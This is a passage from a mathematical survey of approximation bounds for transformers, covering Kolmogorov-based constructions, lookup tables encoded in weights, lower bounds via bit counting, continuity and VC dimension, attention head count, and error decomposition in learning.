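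The differences can be extremely small, however. Suppose there are ten possible tokens, all single numbers between 1 and 2 and more than 0.1 apart, and each sequence has two tokens. The theorem then guarantees a gap of only about 10^(−876,000) between the resulting numbers. The actual gap may be far larger, but the proof does not show that a computer could detect it.

The network uses one feed-forward block before attention to round the inputs and another after it to look up the outputs. This lets it approximate every continuous target function that does not depend on token order, and position encodings remove this restriction. The theorem bounds an average error and gives no approximation rate.

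In *A unified framework on the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) prove universal approximation in the average error without using the construction. They assume only a mild condition on the feed-forward layers and token distinguishability, which means that attention layers can make the tokens of any finite set of sequences all different, apart from sequences that are reorderings of one another.

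Checking every finite set of sequences would be impossible, so Cheng and colleagues show that it is enough to check sets of two. The output of softmax attention is an analytic function of its weights, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero. The difference between two tokens' outputs is also analytic, so if some choice of weights gives the tokens different outputs, almost every choice does. A finite set of sequences has only finitely many pairs of tokens, so almost every choice gives different outputs for all the pairs at once.

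For softmax and several related kinds of attention, one attention layer is enough. If each token can attend to only a few others, the network needs as many attention layers as the number of steps it takes for every token to reach every other. The proof does not give the size of the network or any weights for the feed-forward layers. It resembles Kahane's argument for the inner functions, except that "almost every" is meant in terms of volume, so random attention weights separate a given finite set with probability 1.

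### Six steps for three tokens

*Transformers Can Overcome the Curse of Dimensionality* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives network sizes for every Hölder continuous target. It uses Schmidt-Hieber's version of Kolmogorov's theorem, which interleaves the binary digits of the inputs into a single number, the code, and applies one outer function g to it. The network has one single-head attention layer between two feed-forward blocks.

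They explain the construction for three tokens of two numbers each, written as a matrix with two rows and three columns. The table follows one such matrix through the network. To keep the numbers short, the network uses only the first binary digit of each entry, which is 1 if the entry is at least 0.5.

| Step | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.4) |
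| 1. Shift the columns | (0.7, 0.1) | (2.2, 2.6) | (4.9, 4.4) |
| 2. Extract digits | 486/729 | 6/729 | 54/729 |
| 3. Average by attention | 182/729 | 182/729 | 182/729 |
| 4. Scale to integers | 547 | 547 | 547 |
| 5. Shift again | 547 | 1,276 | 2,005 |
| 6. Look up | output 1 | output 2 | output 3 |

The digits of the first row are 1, 0, 1 and those of the second are 0, 1, 0. Doubling the digits and reading them row by row in base 3 gives the code 0.202020, which is 546/729. Token 1 supplies the first and fourth digits, token 2 the second and fifth, and token 3 the third and sixth. The tokens contribute 486/729, 6/729 and 54/729 respectively, which add up to the code.

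Step 2 requires three different functions, since each token's digits belong in different places, but a feed-forward block applies the same function to every column. The shift in Step 1 puts the columns in separate intervals, so a single function can follow a different formula on each, as with Jiang and Li's position encodings.

Step 5 uses the same trick for the outputs. Attention gives all three tokens the same number, 547, but they usually need different outputs. Adding 0, 729 and 1,458 gives each token its own part of one table. Jiao and colleagues let the constants in a feed-forward block differ between columns, which standard transformers do not. A standard transformer could instead compute each token's position from its shifted input, carry it past the attention layer on the residual connection, and use it for the second shift.

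Attention only averages the tokens. The query and key matrices are zero, so every score is zero and softmax gives each token a weight of one third, whatever the input. This is enough for Kolmogorov's formula, because the feed-forward block has already applied the inner functions and only their sum is missing. Averaging could not distinguish the raw inputs (0.1, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.3), which have the same sum, but it works once that block has recoded the tokens so that different inputs have different sums.

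Recoding also removes the obstacle that Kajitsuka and Sato found for hardmax, because their impossibility theorem concerns an attention layer on its own. When all scores are equal, hardmax averages the tokens just as softmax does, so the six steps would also work with hardmax. The shifted codes in step 5 identify both the grid cell of the whole input and the position of the token. They therefore serve the same purpose as a contextual mapping, although Jiao and colleagues present the absence of one as an advantage of their proof.

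The proof needs some small repairs, none of which enlarges the network. Attention returns an average, so step 4 must also multiply by the number of tokens, which the published weights omit. The function in step 2 adds a constant to the later columns, which we can subtract. It also gives a wrong code for an input of exactly 1, which we can avoid by first capping the inputs slightly below 1. The stated error bound is too small by a factor of 2^β if the table contains the target's value at the lowest corner of each cell, as in the proof, but it is correct if the table contains the value at the centre.

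### The size of the table and the network

Suppose we want an error of 0.01 for a target whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and never change by more than the largest change in any of the six inputs. The theorem's formula gives K = 7 binary digits per input, because 2^(−7) is the first power of 1/2 below 0.01. This cuts the cube into 2^42 cells, about 4.4 trillion, for each of the six outputs. The value at the centre of a cell is within 1/256 of the target everywhere in the cell. Storing that value to eight binary digits adds at most another 1/256, for a total error of at most about 0.008.

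The first version of the network uses ReLU units and the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number. With floor, the network can extract the binary digits of x exactly, since the first is floor(2x) and the second is floor(4x) − 2·floor(2x). Jiao and colleagues can therefore bound the maximum error for networks with floor, but for networks without it they bound only an average error, as Schmidt-Hieber did.

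The first feed-forward block has K + 3 = 10 layers of width 18. The second block, which looks up the values, has 40 layers. The theorem gives its width as

d · (2·⌈τ·(1/ε)²⌉ + 2) · ⌈log₂(2/ε)⌉

where τ is the number of tokens and d the length of each, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For our example this is 960,032.

A lemma in the same paper allows a width of only 84,096. The theorem allows a larger width because it replaces 3^7 = 2,187 with the larger but simpler (1/ε)² = 10,000. The wide network also consists of 16 separate lookups side by side, one for each binary digit of the two numbers in an output token, with zero weights between different lookups.

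The next table compares the number of stored values with the number of weights between the hidden layers of the second block. The first block is far smaller than the second.

| Way of storing the six outputs | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Table with 2^42 cells per output | 2.6 × 10^13 |
| Network with the theorem's width, fully connected | 3.5 × 10^13 |
| Network with the lemma's width, fully connected | 2.7 × 10^11 |
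| The same network without the zero weights | 1.7 × 10^10 |

The network has more weights than the table has entries at the width stated in the theorem, but about 1,600 times fewer at the narrower width. The table could also be smaller, because cells of side 1/50 are fine enough for an error of 0.01. Six tables with cells of this size have about 9 × 10^10 entries in total.

The network's advantage grows as the error ε shrinks and as the number of inputs rises. For six inputs, the table's size grows like (1/ε)^6 and the network's like (1/ε)^4, up to logarithmic factors. The network's exponent stays at 4 for any number of inputs. For the toy sequence of eight tokens with four numbers each, a table with K = 7 has about 2.7 × 10^67 cells per output, while the theorem's network has about 6 × 10^15 weights.

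The choice of 40 layers is arbitrary. The lemma allows a smaller width if we add layers, and with 299 layers each lookup needs a width of only 8. The second block then has about 300,000 weights. To be able to store any possible table, it needs an average of hundreds of millions of binary digits per weight.

The lookup does not use the continuity of g, which was Schmidt-Hieber's reason for choosing base 3. The second block treats the codes as labels, so any other numbering of the cells would work if each token could compute its part of the label separately. For example, interleaving the digits in base 2 would reduce the largest label from 3.3 × 10^20, which ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent exactly, to 1.3 × 10^13, which it can. Kolmogorov's theorem contributes the idea of identifying a cell by a sum over tokens, and the savings come from the lookup.

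### Putting the table into a few weights

Jiao and colleagues write out the weights for the shifts, digit extraction, attention and scaling. For the lookup, they rely on earlier results on feed-forward networks, mostly by Zuowei Shen, Haizhao Yang and Shijun Zhang.

Their second version, which also allows the function 2^x as an activation, shows most clearly how a small network can look up an entry in a table. Suppose the table is 1, 0, 1, 1. We store it as the binary number 0.1011, which is 0.6875 in decimal. To read the third entry, we multiply by 2² to get 2.75 and discard the whole part. The remainder, 0.75, is at least 1/2, so the entry is 1. To read the second entry, we multiply by 2 to get 1.375. The remainder, 0.375, is below 1/2, so the entry is 0. The network computes the power of 2 from the position in the table and needs only one weight to store the whole table.

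The second block now has six layers of width 48. But the table has an entry for every label up to 3.3 × 10^20, so the weight that holds it has that many binary digits, or about 41 exabytes. The block has 16 weights of this size. With labels in base 2, each would still need 1.6 terabytes. The weights are explicit in that anyone who knows the target function can write down their digits one by one.

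In the last two versions, the second block has a fixed size of three layers of width 3d, or six in our example. One version allows ReLU, floor and any non-polynomial analytic function, such as the sine. The other replaces the sine with 1/(α + x), where α is a transcendental number such as π. In 2021, Dmitry Yarotsky called activation functions of this kind super-expressive.

The proof first turns the labels 1, 2, 3, … into numbers a_1, a_2, a_3, … that are rationally independent, meaning that a linear combination of them with rational coefficients is zero only if all the coefficients are zero. It then multiplies them all by one weight w and keeps the fractional parts. With a suitable real w, these fractional parts match any list of values between 0 and 1 to any desired accuracy, so a single weight can reproduce the whole table.

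For example, suppose a_1 = 1, a_2 = √2, and the table should contain 0.3 and 0.8. The weight w = 13.3 gives 0.3 and 0.809, and w = 153.3 gives 0.3 and 0.799. Larger weights can come closer.

This part of the proof shows only that w exists, without giving a formula for it or a bound on its size. We can estimate the size roughly by treating the fractional parts as random. If a table has M entries and each must be correct to within 0.005, a random w succeeds with probability 0.01^M, so we expect to search up to about 100^M. For the 1.3 × 10^13 labels that can occur in our example, w would have about 26 trillion decimal digits.

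Neither version specifies w. The version with the sine also relies on an existence result for the weights inside the sine. The version with 1/(π + x) needs no such result there, because the numbers 1/(π + 1), 1/(π + 2) and so on are always rationally independent. The second block has a fixed size, but the first still needs K + 3 layers to extract the digits.

### The same targets with ReLU alone

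In the same month, April 2025, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression*, published rates for the same targets and transformers with only ReLU units in their feed-forward layers. The number of parameters grows like

(1/ε)^(dτ/β)

which is (1/ε)^6 for a Lipschitz target in our example. This is the growth of an ordinary table, and the curse of dimensionality is back.

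Their main theorem does not use Kolmogorov's theorem. The first feed-forward layer rounds the inputs to a grid, and a single attention head identifies the sequence using Kajitsuka and Sato's construction. The second feed-forward layer looks up the outputs with three ReLU units for each token of each possible grid sequence. The three units form a narrow spike that is 1 at the number identifying the token and 0 at the other tokens' numbers, and the network multiplies the spike by the stored output.

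The constants are large. For a function of six inputs whose Hölder constant and size are at most 1, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 144·ε. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, we have to set ε to 1/14,400, and the hidden layer then has about 10^26 units.

The guarantee covers the average error. To bound the maximum error, the regression paper must also handle inputs close to the boundaries between cells, where a continuous function cannot reproduce a jump. In a trick adapted from feed-forward networks, the network evaluates the approximation at x − δ, x and x + δ and takes the middle value. If δ is small, at most one of the three points lies in a strip near a boundary where the approximation may fail, so at least two of the values are accurate, and the middle one is too. The network repeats this for each input number, so six inputs require 3^6 = 729 copies of the original network,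 each with its own attention head.

Another theorem in the regression paper does build on Kolmogorov's theorem. Its proof uses Schmidt-Hieber's code, extracts the digits with ReLU units and averages the tokens, as in the six steps. The result holds for any attention mechanism that can compute an average, but the transformer's width again grows like (1/ε)^(dτ/β). This proof and the six-step construction share the code and the averaging, so we can compare how their second blocks grow for Lipschitz targets with six inputs.

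| Activation functions | Width of the second block | Where the network keeps the table |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1/ε)^6 | value by value in its weights |
| ReLU and floor | (1/ε)² · log(1/ε) | in the digits of many weights |
| ReLU, floor and 2^x | log(1/ε) | in the digits of 16 weights |
| ReLU, floor and sine or 1/(π + x) | constant | in one number for each coordinate of a token |

The activation functions account for the differences. Neither Kolmogorov's theorem nor attention removes the curse of dimensionality. Depth also matters, but even very deep ReLU networks only halve the exponent for general Lipschitz target functions.

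Networks that use floor or similar functions are also hard to train. Floor is flat between its jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to the slope of the error, gets no signal through it. A construction that depends on floor therefore gives us little information about the ReLU networks and similar models that engineers train.

Other approaches avoid exponential growth without unusual activation functions, but they restrict the target functions. Jiao and colleagues note that Iryna Gurevych, Michael Kohler and Gözde Gül Şahin had already proved rates that avoid the curse of dimensionality for targets composed of simpler functions, using a hardmax variant of attention.

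### Steering a frozen transformer

Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi (2024) used Kolmogorov's theorem for a different problem in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*. They keep all the weights of a transformer fixed and change only a prefix, a list of vectors placed in front of the input. They ask whether, for any continuous target, some prefix can make the network approximate it.

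The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports that a transformer can approximate a target function when only its prefix changes. One attention head is enough for a continuous function, while the number of layers for a sequence-to-sequence target grows in proportion to the sequence length. The prefix has to contain the information about the target. Attention is well suited to reading it, because a head can compare the input with each prefix vector and return the values of the closest ones.

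This takes an enormous number of parameters. According to Jiao and colleagues, it is of order

(1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²)

where m is the dimension of the input space. The exponent is 28 for m = 1 and 54 for m = 2. At ε = 0.01, these give 10^56 and 10^108, before constants. A grid with cells of side 0.01 has 100 and 10,000 cells, respectively. The exponent here grows with the square of the dimension, whereas a table's grows only in proportion to it. This is an upper bound for one construction, and shorter prefixes may well suffice.

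The prefix consists of arbitrary real numbers, whereas a user's prompt consists of words from a finite vocabulary. The survey lists approximating discrete functions by prompting as an open problem. The theorem therefore shows what a frozen network can compute when we control its internal inputs with unlimited precision, not what a written prompt can make a language model do.

### Results from 2026

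The journal version of the six-step construction (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Machine Learning Research*) has the same growth rates for the ReLU-and-floor network. Other work from 2026 on approximation by transformers has moved away from Kolmogorov's theorem and relies more on attention.

In *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026), attention itself performs the lookup, whereas the attention weights in the six-step network are the same for every input. The proof approximates a Hölder continuous target by a weighted average of its values at a set of centres in the input cube. Softmax supplies the weights, which sum to 1 and are largest for the centres near the input. Small errors in the scores have little effect, as in Jiang and Li's derivation, but this theorem bounds the maximum error rather than an average. The network still stores local values of the target, so a general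 Lipschitz target needs about as many centres as a grid has cells.

*Transformer Approximations from ReLUs* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the non-constructive steps with an explicit recipe for turning any ReLU network into a transformer made only of attention layers. The transformer has three attention layers for each layer of the ReLU network, and its number of heads is proportional to the ReLU network's width. Researchers with a good ReLU network for a particular target can therefore write out the weights of a transformer of comparable size.

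The construction approximates the maximum in ReLU using softmax with very large scores. The factor multiplying the scores grows roughly like W^(L+1)/ε for a ReLU network of width W with L layers, and faster if the weights are large. For W = 100, L = 10 and ε = 0.01, the factor is about 10^24.

With six inputs and seven binary digits, Schmidt-Hieber's network has 17 hidden layers, so the recipe would give a transformer with 54 attention layers. The transformer would also need on the order of 2^42 heads, because the last hidden layer of the ReLU network has about one unit for every cell. An explicit translation of a large network therefore gives a large transformer. Hu and colleagues argue that the translation is useful for specific targets such as multiplication, reciprocals and minimum or maximum, for which small ReLU networks already exist. They point out that universal results give the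 resources needed to approximate a whole class of functions, and are often much looser than a particular application requires.

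## Lower bounds: how small a network can be

The constructions above prove that networks of certain sizes are enough, but far smaller networks might also work. A lower bound proves that no network below some size can approximate every target in a class. Any such proof must restrict the weights, the activation function or the way we choose the weights, because some networks with a fixed number of unrestricted weights can approximate every continuous target.

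### Counting bits

If a network's weights take up R bits, the network can compute at most 2^R different functions. We can therefore bound R from below by counting target functions so far apart that no single function approximates two of them.

Consider the functions of six variables on the unit cube that lie between 0 and 1 and never change by more than the largest change in any input. A network that can approximate all of them to within 0.01 needs weights that hold at least 13.8 billion bits, or 1.7 gigabytes. Cutting the cube into 49 pieces along each axis gives 49^6, or about 13.8 billion, small cubes. Each small cube gets a bump that is zero on its surface and rises with slope 1 to a height of 1/98 at its centre. Each bump can point up or down, and adding any combination of bumps to the constant 1/2 gives one of these functions. Two different combinations are 1/49 apart at the centre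 of some cube, so no function is within 0.01 of both. Each combination therefore needs its own weights, which takes at least one bit for each small cube.

For targets of d variables that are Hölder continuous with exponent β, the same argument shows that N weights of b bits each must satisfy

N · b ≥ c · (1/ε)^(d/β)

In the example, (1/ε)^6 is 10^12 and the constant c is about 1/72. This many bits, up to a constant factor, are also enough, because neighbouring cells have similar values and a few bits per cell can record the changes. Kolmogorov introduced this measure of a class of functions in the 1950s and called it ε-entropy.

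In our example, the three-parameter design, which stores the target in the digits of its weights, therefore needs at least 4.6 billion bits per parameter on average. The ReLU-and-floor transformer of Jiao and colleagues has on the order of (1/ε)^4 weights, up to logarithmic factors, so for small ε each weight needs about (1/ε)² bits on average.

Almost all of the bump targets are hard to approximate. A network with half the necessary bits can approximate at most one in 2^(6.9 billion) of them.

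The counting argument also works for average errors, which many of the transformer theorems bound. Two combinations that differ in a single bump are almost the same on average, so the argument must use combinations that differ in many bumps. A result in coding theory gives a set of 2^(M/8) combinations of M bumps in which any two differ in at least M/8 places, so only the constant c changes. *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) uses a similar encoding argument to prove that its networks are as small as possible.

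To bound the number of weights rather than bits, we have to limit the useful precision of each weight. Consider a network with ten layers of 3,000 units and weights of magnitude at most 100. Each layer can magnify a rounding error by at most about 300,000, so ten layers magnify it by at most about 10^55. About 60 decimal digits per weight, or 200 bits, therefore work as well as unlimited precision, and the network needs at least 70 million weights. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) imposes such limits in general by letting the depth grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of weights, and the magnitude of the weights no faster than a power of their number. Under similar limits, *Maximally Spread Out Measures and Implications for Phase Transitions in Approximation Theory* (2026) proves that ReLU networks are optimal for functions with r continuous derivatives,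 where the exponent is d/r.

### Weights that depend continuously on the target

Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli found a bound in 1989 that allows weights of unlimited precision. They assume instead that a small change in the target causes only a small change in the weights. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, states the result for functions whose derivatives up to order n are at most 1. If W weights depend continuously on the target and give a maximum error of at most ε for the whole class, then

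W ≥ c · (1/ε)^(d/n)

If a network has a single weight that varies continuously with the target, it cannot approximate every combination of two bumps to within 0.01. Suppose each bump can point up or down with any height up to 1/98, and at least one has the full height. The possible pairs of heights then form the outline of a square. Each pair has a mirror image, in which both bumps are reversed. Halfway around the square, the pair and its mirror image have swapped places, so the difference between their weights has changed sign. Because the weight varies continuously, the difference must be zero somewhere on the way. There the network computes the same function for both targets, although they differ by 1/49 at the centre of a full-height bump, so at least one of the errors exceeds 0.01.

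The Borsuk–Ulam theorem of topology extends this to any number of bumps. If there are fewer weights than bumps, some target and its mirror image get the same weights. For six variables and an error of 0.01, we need at least 13.8 billion weights, however precise they are. The argument doesn't depend on how the network computes its output from the weights, so neither attention nor a super-expressive activation function lowers this bound.

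This bound limits stable fitting procedures. Suppose we train a network with a smooth activation function by gradient descent, with fixed starting weights, example inputs and number of steps. Each step is a continuous function of the current weights and the example outputs, so the final weights depend continuously on the target. With fewer than 13.8 billion weights, such training cannot reduce the maximum error to 0.01 for every target in the class, however many examples it uses. The argument does not quite cover ReLU networks, because the slope of ReLU jumps at zero.

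Networks that store a table in the digits of a few weights violate the continuity assumption. When a table value crosses 1/2, its first binary digit changes from 0 to 1, and the weight that holds this digit jumps. A tiny measurement error in the target can therefore change the weights substantially. The weights of a staircase network depend continuously on the target, and so do the output weights of Kurková's and Schmidt-Hieber's networks.

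The bound concerns the worst target in the class. The networks in *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) beat the continuous rate, so their weights cannot depend continuously on the target across the whole class. The paper notes that continuous weights may still be possible for most targets of practical interest. *Simultaneous Neural Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2021) says that, to its authors' knowledge, no efficient algorithm reaches these rates in high dimension, even where continuous weights exist.

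Letting the weights depend discontinuously on the target function helps some networks more than others. According to *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (2017), it reduces the error of deep networks by at least a factor logarithmic in their size. For networks with complex-valued weights, *Optimal approximation using complex-valued neural networks* (2023) constructs an activation function with which discontinuous weight selection achieves a better rate than any continuous selection can. Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt proved in 1999 that even in networks with one hidden layer, the optimal weights generally depend discontinuously on the target.

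### Bounds from the VC dimension

For ReLU networks, we can drop the assumptions about precision and continuity. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a network is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way, where an output above some threshold counts as "yes" and any other output as "no". A network that can approximate every bump target can label the centres of the small cubes in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least the number of cubes, which is of order (1/ε)^(d/n).

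Upper bounds on the VC dimension then limit the network. For a fixed input, the output of a ReLU network is a piecewise polynomial in its weights, and polynomials of limited degree in W variables can produce only a limited number of yes/no patterns. The VC dimension is at most of order W² for any depth, and at most of order L²·W·log W for L layers. Yarotsky concludes that a ReLU network for the whole class needs at least

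c · (1/ε)^(d/(2n))

weights. If the depth grows only like a power of log(1/ε), the exponent is d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Yarotsky also constructs networks of logarithmic depth that match this second bound, again up to logarithms. For Lipschitz targets of six variables, great depth and unlimited precision can therefore reduce the exponent from 6 to 3 at most.

These bounds don't apply to some other activation functions. With sine, a single weight w can give sin(wx) any pattern of signs at the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, so the VC dimension is infinite. The ReLU bound also doesn't apply to networks that use floor, which is why the ReLU-and-floor transformer can have an exponent of 4 even with 32 variables.

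A network can store information in its wiring as well as in its weights. Yarotsky uses this to approximate Lipschitz functions of one variable. For an error of 10^(−6), a plain piecewise linear approximation uses a million pieces. Yarotsky's uses about 286,000 coarser pieces and adds the fine detail from at most 2,187 patterns. Each piece is wired to the pattern it needs, a choice that stores about 11 bits, and many pieces share each pattern. The resulting size, of order 1/(ε·log(1/ε)), is below the bound for continuous weights.

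Adapting the wiring still does not remove the curse of dimensionality. Yarotsky constructs a single function that needs at least (1/ε)^(d/(9n)) units at infinitely many accuracies ε, even if the architecture can change with ε. The function is a sum of hard-to-approximate functions with rapidly shrinking coefficients, much like Kiselman's example for polynomials.

Some lower bounds apply even to targets as simple as x². A ReLU network with a single input computes a piecewise linear function, and with one hidden layer of U units it has at most about 2U pieces. Approximating x² to within an error ε with one hidden layer takes on the order of ε^(−1/2) units, so reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes ten times as many. A deep network can fold the interval in half repeatedly, doubling the number of pieces with each fold. Six folds give 64 pieces and an error of 0.00006, and the number of units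 grows only like log(1/ε).

Function classes that avoid the curse of dimensionality also have lower bounds. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that in 1996 Makovoz improved Barron's rate for m neurons from m^(−1/2) to m^(−1/2−1/(2d)) and proved a matching lower bound. At this rate, halving the error for Barron's class with d = 32 variables takes about 3.8 times as many neurons, and the factor approaches 4 as the number of variables grows.

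### Transformers for Hölder targets

Softmax uses the exponential function, so the VC bounds for ReLU networks do not apply directly to transformers. He, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, use a bound from a textbook by Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett that allows exponentials. If a program with ω parameters takes t steps, its VC dimension is at most

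t² · ω · (ω + 19·log₂(9ω))

In a transformer of fixed width, both t and ω are proportional to the number of blocks B, so the VC dimension is at most of order B⁴. For targets with d inputs in total, the VC dimension must be at least of order (1/ε)^(d/β). The transformer therefore needs at least of order (1/ε)^(d/(4β)) blocks.

He and colleagues measure the error in root mean square, so a network may be wrong at any particular set of points, and this argument needs an extra step. We can shift the grid of points slightly within the cubes so that the network has the right sign at most of the points for most of the bump targets. This implies a VC dimension of the same order.

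They also construct a transformer with on the order of (1/ε)^(d/β) blocks that reaches the required accuracy. Unlike the earlier constructions with explicit rates, it keeps the residual connections in the feed-forward layers. A single softmax head identifies the sequence, as in Kajitsuka and Sato's proof. The transformer then looks up the outputs, using two feed-forward layers for each token of each grid sequence. With three tokens of two numbers each and 50 grid values per number, the lookup takes about 94 billion layers.

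For Lipschitz targets with six inputs and an error of 0.01, the lower bound is 1,000 blocks and the upper bound is 10^12, ignoring constants. He and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the loose bound on the VC dimension. They also show that the VC dimension of these transformers can be at least of order B², so a tighter bound on it could raise the lower bound to at most (1/ε)^(d/(2β)), or a million blocks in this example.

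For a transformer with one attention layer and one head, we can prove the larger exponent. Anthony and Bartlett give a sharper bound on the VC dimension of programs that evaluate few exponentials. The attention layer evaluates one exponential for each pair of tokens, or 64 for the toy sequence, however wide the feed-forward blocks are. If these blocks use ReLU and the sequence length is fixed, the VC dimension is at most of order W², as for a ReLU network. The transformer therefore needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^(d/(2β)) weights, which is (1/ε)^16 for Lipschitz targets on the toy sequence.

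### Too few heads

The bounds so far cover whole classes of Hölder functions and depend little on attention. Penghao Yu, Haotian Jiang and colleagues study targets that attention handles well in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*. They choose D functions f_1, …, f_D of a single token and, for each one, a set S_i that contains at least a quarter of the positions. Let z_i be the smallest value of f_i over the tokens in S_i. A D-retrieval target returns

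H = F_0(z_1, …, z_D)

for a function F_0 with continuous derivatives. For single-number tokens, the sum of the largest and smallest token is an example with D = 2, because the largest x equals 1 minus the smallest 1 − x. The lower bound assumes that each f_i has a curved minimum, so strictly it covers variants such as x² and (1 − x)².

The transformer has one attention layer and reads its single output from an extra token at the end of the sequence. Each head returns n numbers. The theorem has three parts.

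- With D heads and n = 2, on the order of (1/ε)^γ parameters are enough. The exponent γ depends on how easily feed-forward networks approximate F_0 and the f_i, but not on the sequence length.
- With s heads, where s is less than D, the network needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^k parameters, and k grows with the sequence length.
- With one head and n at least τd, the length of the whole sequence written as one list, on the order of (1/ε)^(1+γ) parameters are enough.

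With enough heads, each head computes one minimum. Its scores are −f_i times a large factor, minus a penalty for positions outside S_i, so softmax puts almost all the weight on the smallest value in S_i. For 64 tokens and a factor of 10,000, the weighted average is within about 0.0024 of the minimum. The final feed-forward block then only has to compute F_0.

With too few heads, the exponent in the lower bound is

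k = (τ/4 − s − D + 1) / ((n+1)s + 1) − 1

The table gives k for D = 2 and a single head (s = 1).

| Tokens in the sequence | n = 2 | n = 8 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.97 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 0.4 | −0.79 |
| 128 | 6.5 | 2.0 | −0.55 |
| 1,024 | 62.5 | 24.4 | 2.8 |

The bound is informative only when k is positive, which requires τ > 4((n+2)s + D). With eight heads of 64 numbers each and D = 9, the sequence must be longer than 2,148 tokens. In Yu and colleagues' synthetic experiments, where D = 4 and n = 8, k is negative for three heads even at the longest length, 128 tokens.

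The proof counts sequences. For at least one f_i, none of the s heads puts its highest weight near the minimum. Near that minimum, each of τ/4 − s − D + 1 tokens can take about 1/ε chosen values, which gives about (1/ε)^(τ/4 − s − D + 1) sequences. The heads summarise each sequence in (n+1)s numbers, namely the n outputs and the total attention weight of each head. When k is positive, there are so many sequences that two of them must have summaries that differ by only about ε^(k+1), although their target values differ by at least 3ε. The feed-forward block therefore has to magnify the difference between the summaries by a factor of order ε^(−k). If the block has two layers and no weight exceeds 1, its slope is at most proportional to its number of units, so it needs on the order of ε^(−k) units.

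This bound depends heavily on the limit on the weights. For k = 2.5 and ε = 0.0001, the block needs on the order of 10^10 units, but with weights of up to 100,000 a single unit could supply the same slope. An earlier version of the paper acknowledges that with very large weights, on the order of (1/ε)^(γ+1) parameters are enough, and calls this unrealistic. It also gives a weaker bound, with exponent k/4, for feed-forward blocks of up to five layers. Unlike the weights, the factor by which softmax multiplies its scores has no limit.

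The bound also requires the accuracy ε to be much smaller than 1/τ, because the proof needs many distinguishable values for each token and their number is of order 1/(τε).

D-retrieval targets can approximate every continuous function of the sequence, but this does not extend the lower bound to all such functions. The proof of this approximation result uses a separate minimum for every subset containing a quarter of the positions, so for 64 tokens D is more than 10^14. However, k can be positive only if D is below 16.

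The wide head works like the slots in the representation without Kolmogorov's theorem. In both, attention passes on the whole sequence and the feed-forward block computes the target. The transformers built from Kolmogorov's theorem divide the work in the same way, and the lower bound does not exclude them. A head that returns τ/4 or more numbers, like Jiang and Li's, makes k negative. The head in the six-step construction returns only one number, but the construction violates the assumptions by using large weights and a deeper feed-forward block to distinguish nearby codes.

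The wide head is efficient here only because the target is easy for a feed-forward network. A ReLU network with two hidden layers can approximate the maximum of τ numbers to within ε using about 2τ/ε units per layer.

Yu and colleagues conjecture that with L layers of h heads, efficient approximation requires L·h to be at least D. They also mention a related bound by Noah Amsel, Gilad Yehudai and Joan Bruna on the rank of the attention scores. To approximate a target that finds nearest neighbours, a network needs exponentially many heads if their rank is too low, whatever the sequence length.

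### Inputs that fill only part of the space

The bounds for Hölder functions assume that the network must be accurate on the whole cube. If the inputs lie on a smooth p-dimensional surface inside it, only about (1/δ)^p cubes of side δ meet the surface, and counting bits gives the exponent p/β instead of d/β. If each of the eight tokens in the toy sequence lies on a curve, the sequences lie in an eight-dimensional set. For Lipschitz targets and an error of 0.1, the count then falls from 10^32 to 10^8 bits, ignoring constants.

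Transformers can exploit this. Shi and Labate (2026), in *Dimension-independent Approximations on Low-dimensional Manifolds using Transformers*, consider Hölder targets on a smooth surface and prove a maximum error of at most

C · N^(−β/p_e)

where N is a resolution parameter that sets the size of the network. Neither C nor the effective dimension p_e depends on the number of input variables. A rate with the right exponent would be of little use if C grew quickly with that number, as it can for images with many thousands of pixels.

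The network first maps its input linearly into a space of p_e dimensions, almost preserving the distances between points on the surface. It then approximates the target on a grid in this smaller space. A version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which concerns projecting points into fewer dimensions, guarantees that a suitable map exists but does not construct it. The dimension p_e depends on p, on how sharply the surface bends, and on how close it comes to itself. It can be larger than p, so the rate may be slower than we would expect from the bit count. In a numerical test, Shi and Labate placed the same circle in spaces of 2 to 512 dimensions and found almost the same error each time.

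The transformer in the theorem has one head per block and uses ReLU instead of softmax in its attention. A negative score gives a weight of exactly zero, so attention can exclude chosen tokens completely. Softmax weights are always positive and only approach zero as the gaps between scores grow. The theorem therefore does not directly cover standard transformers.

A target can be hard to approximate even when its inputs form a low-dimensional set. The eight-token sequences from a 1,000-word vocabulary form a set of dimension 0, but a network that can represent any assignment of yes/no answers to them needs 10^24 bits.

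## Theorems about learning from samples

The bounds so far concern the best network of a given size for a known target. A trained network has further errors from its data and from training.

### Three sources of error

We can measure a network by its mean squared difference from the target on new inputs. Let f_best be the closest network of a given design, f_fit the one that fits the training examples best, and f_train the one that training returns. Then

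error(f_train) = error(f_best) + [error(f_fit) − error(f_best)] + [error(f_train) − error(f_fit)]

The approximation error is error(f_best). The estimation error, error(f_fit) − error(f_best), arises because the examples are noisy and limited in number. The optimisation error, error(f_train) − error(f_fit), can be negative because f_train may follow the noise less closely than f_fit and so do better on new inputs.

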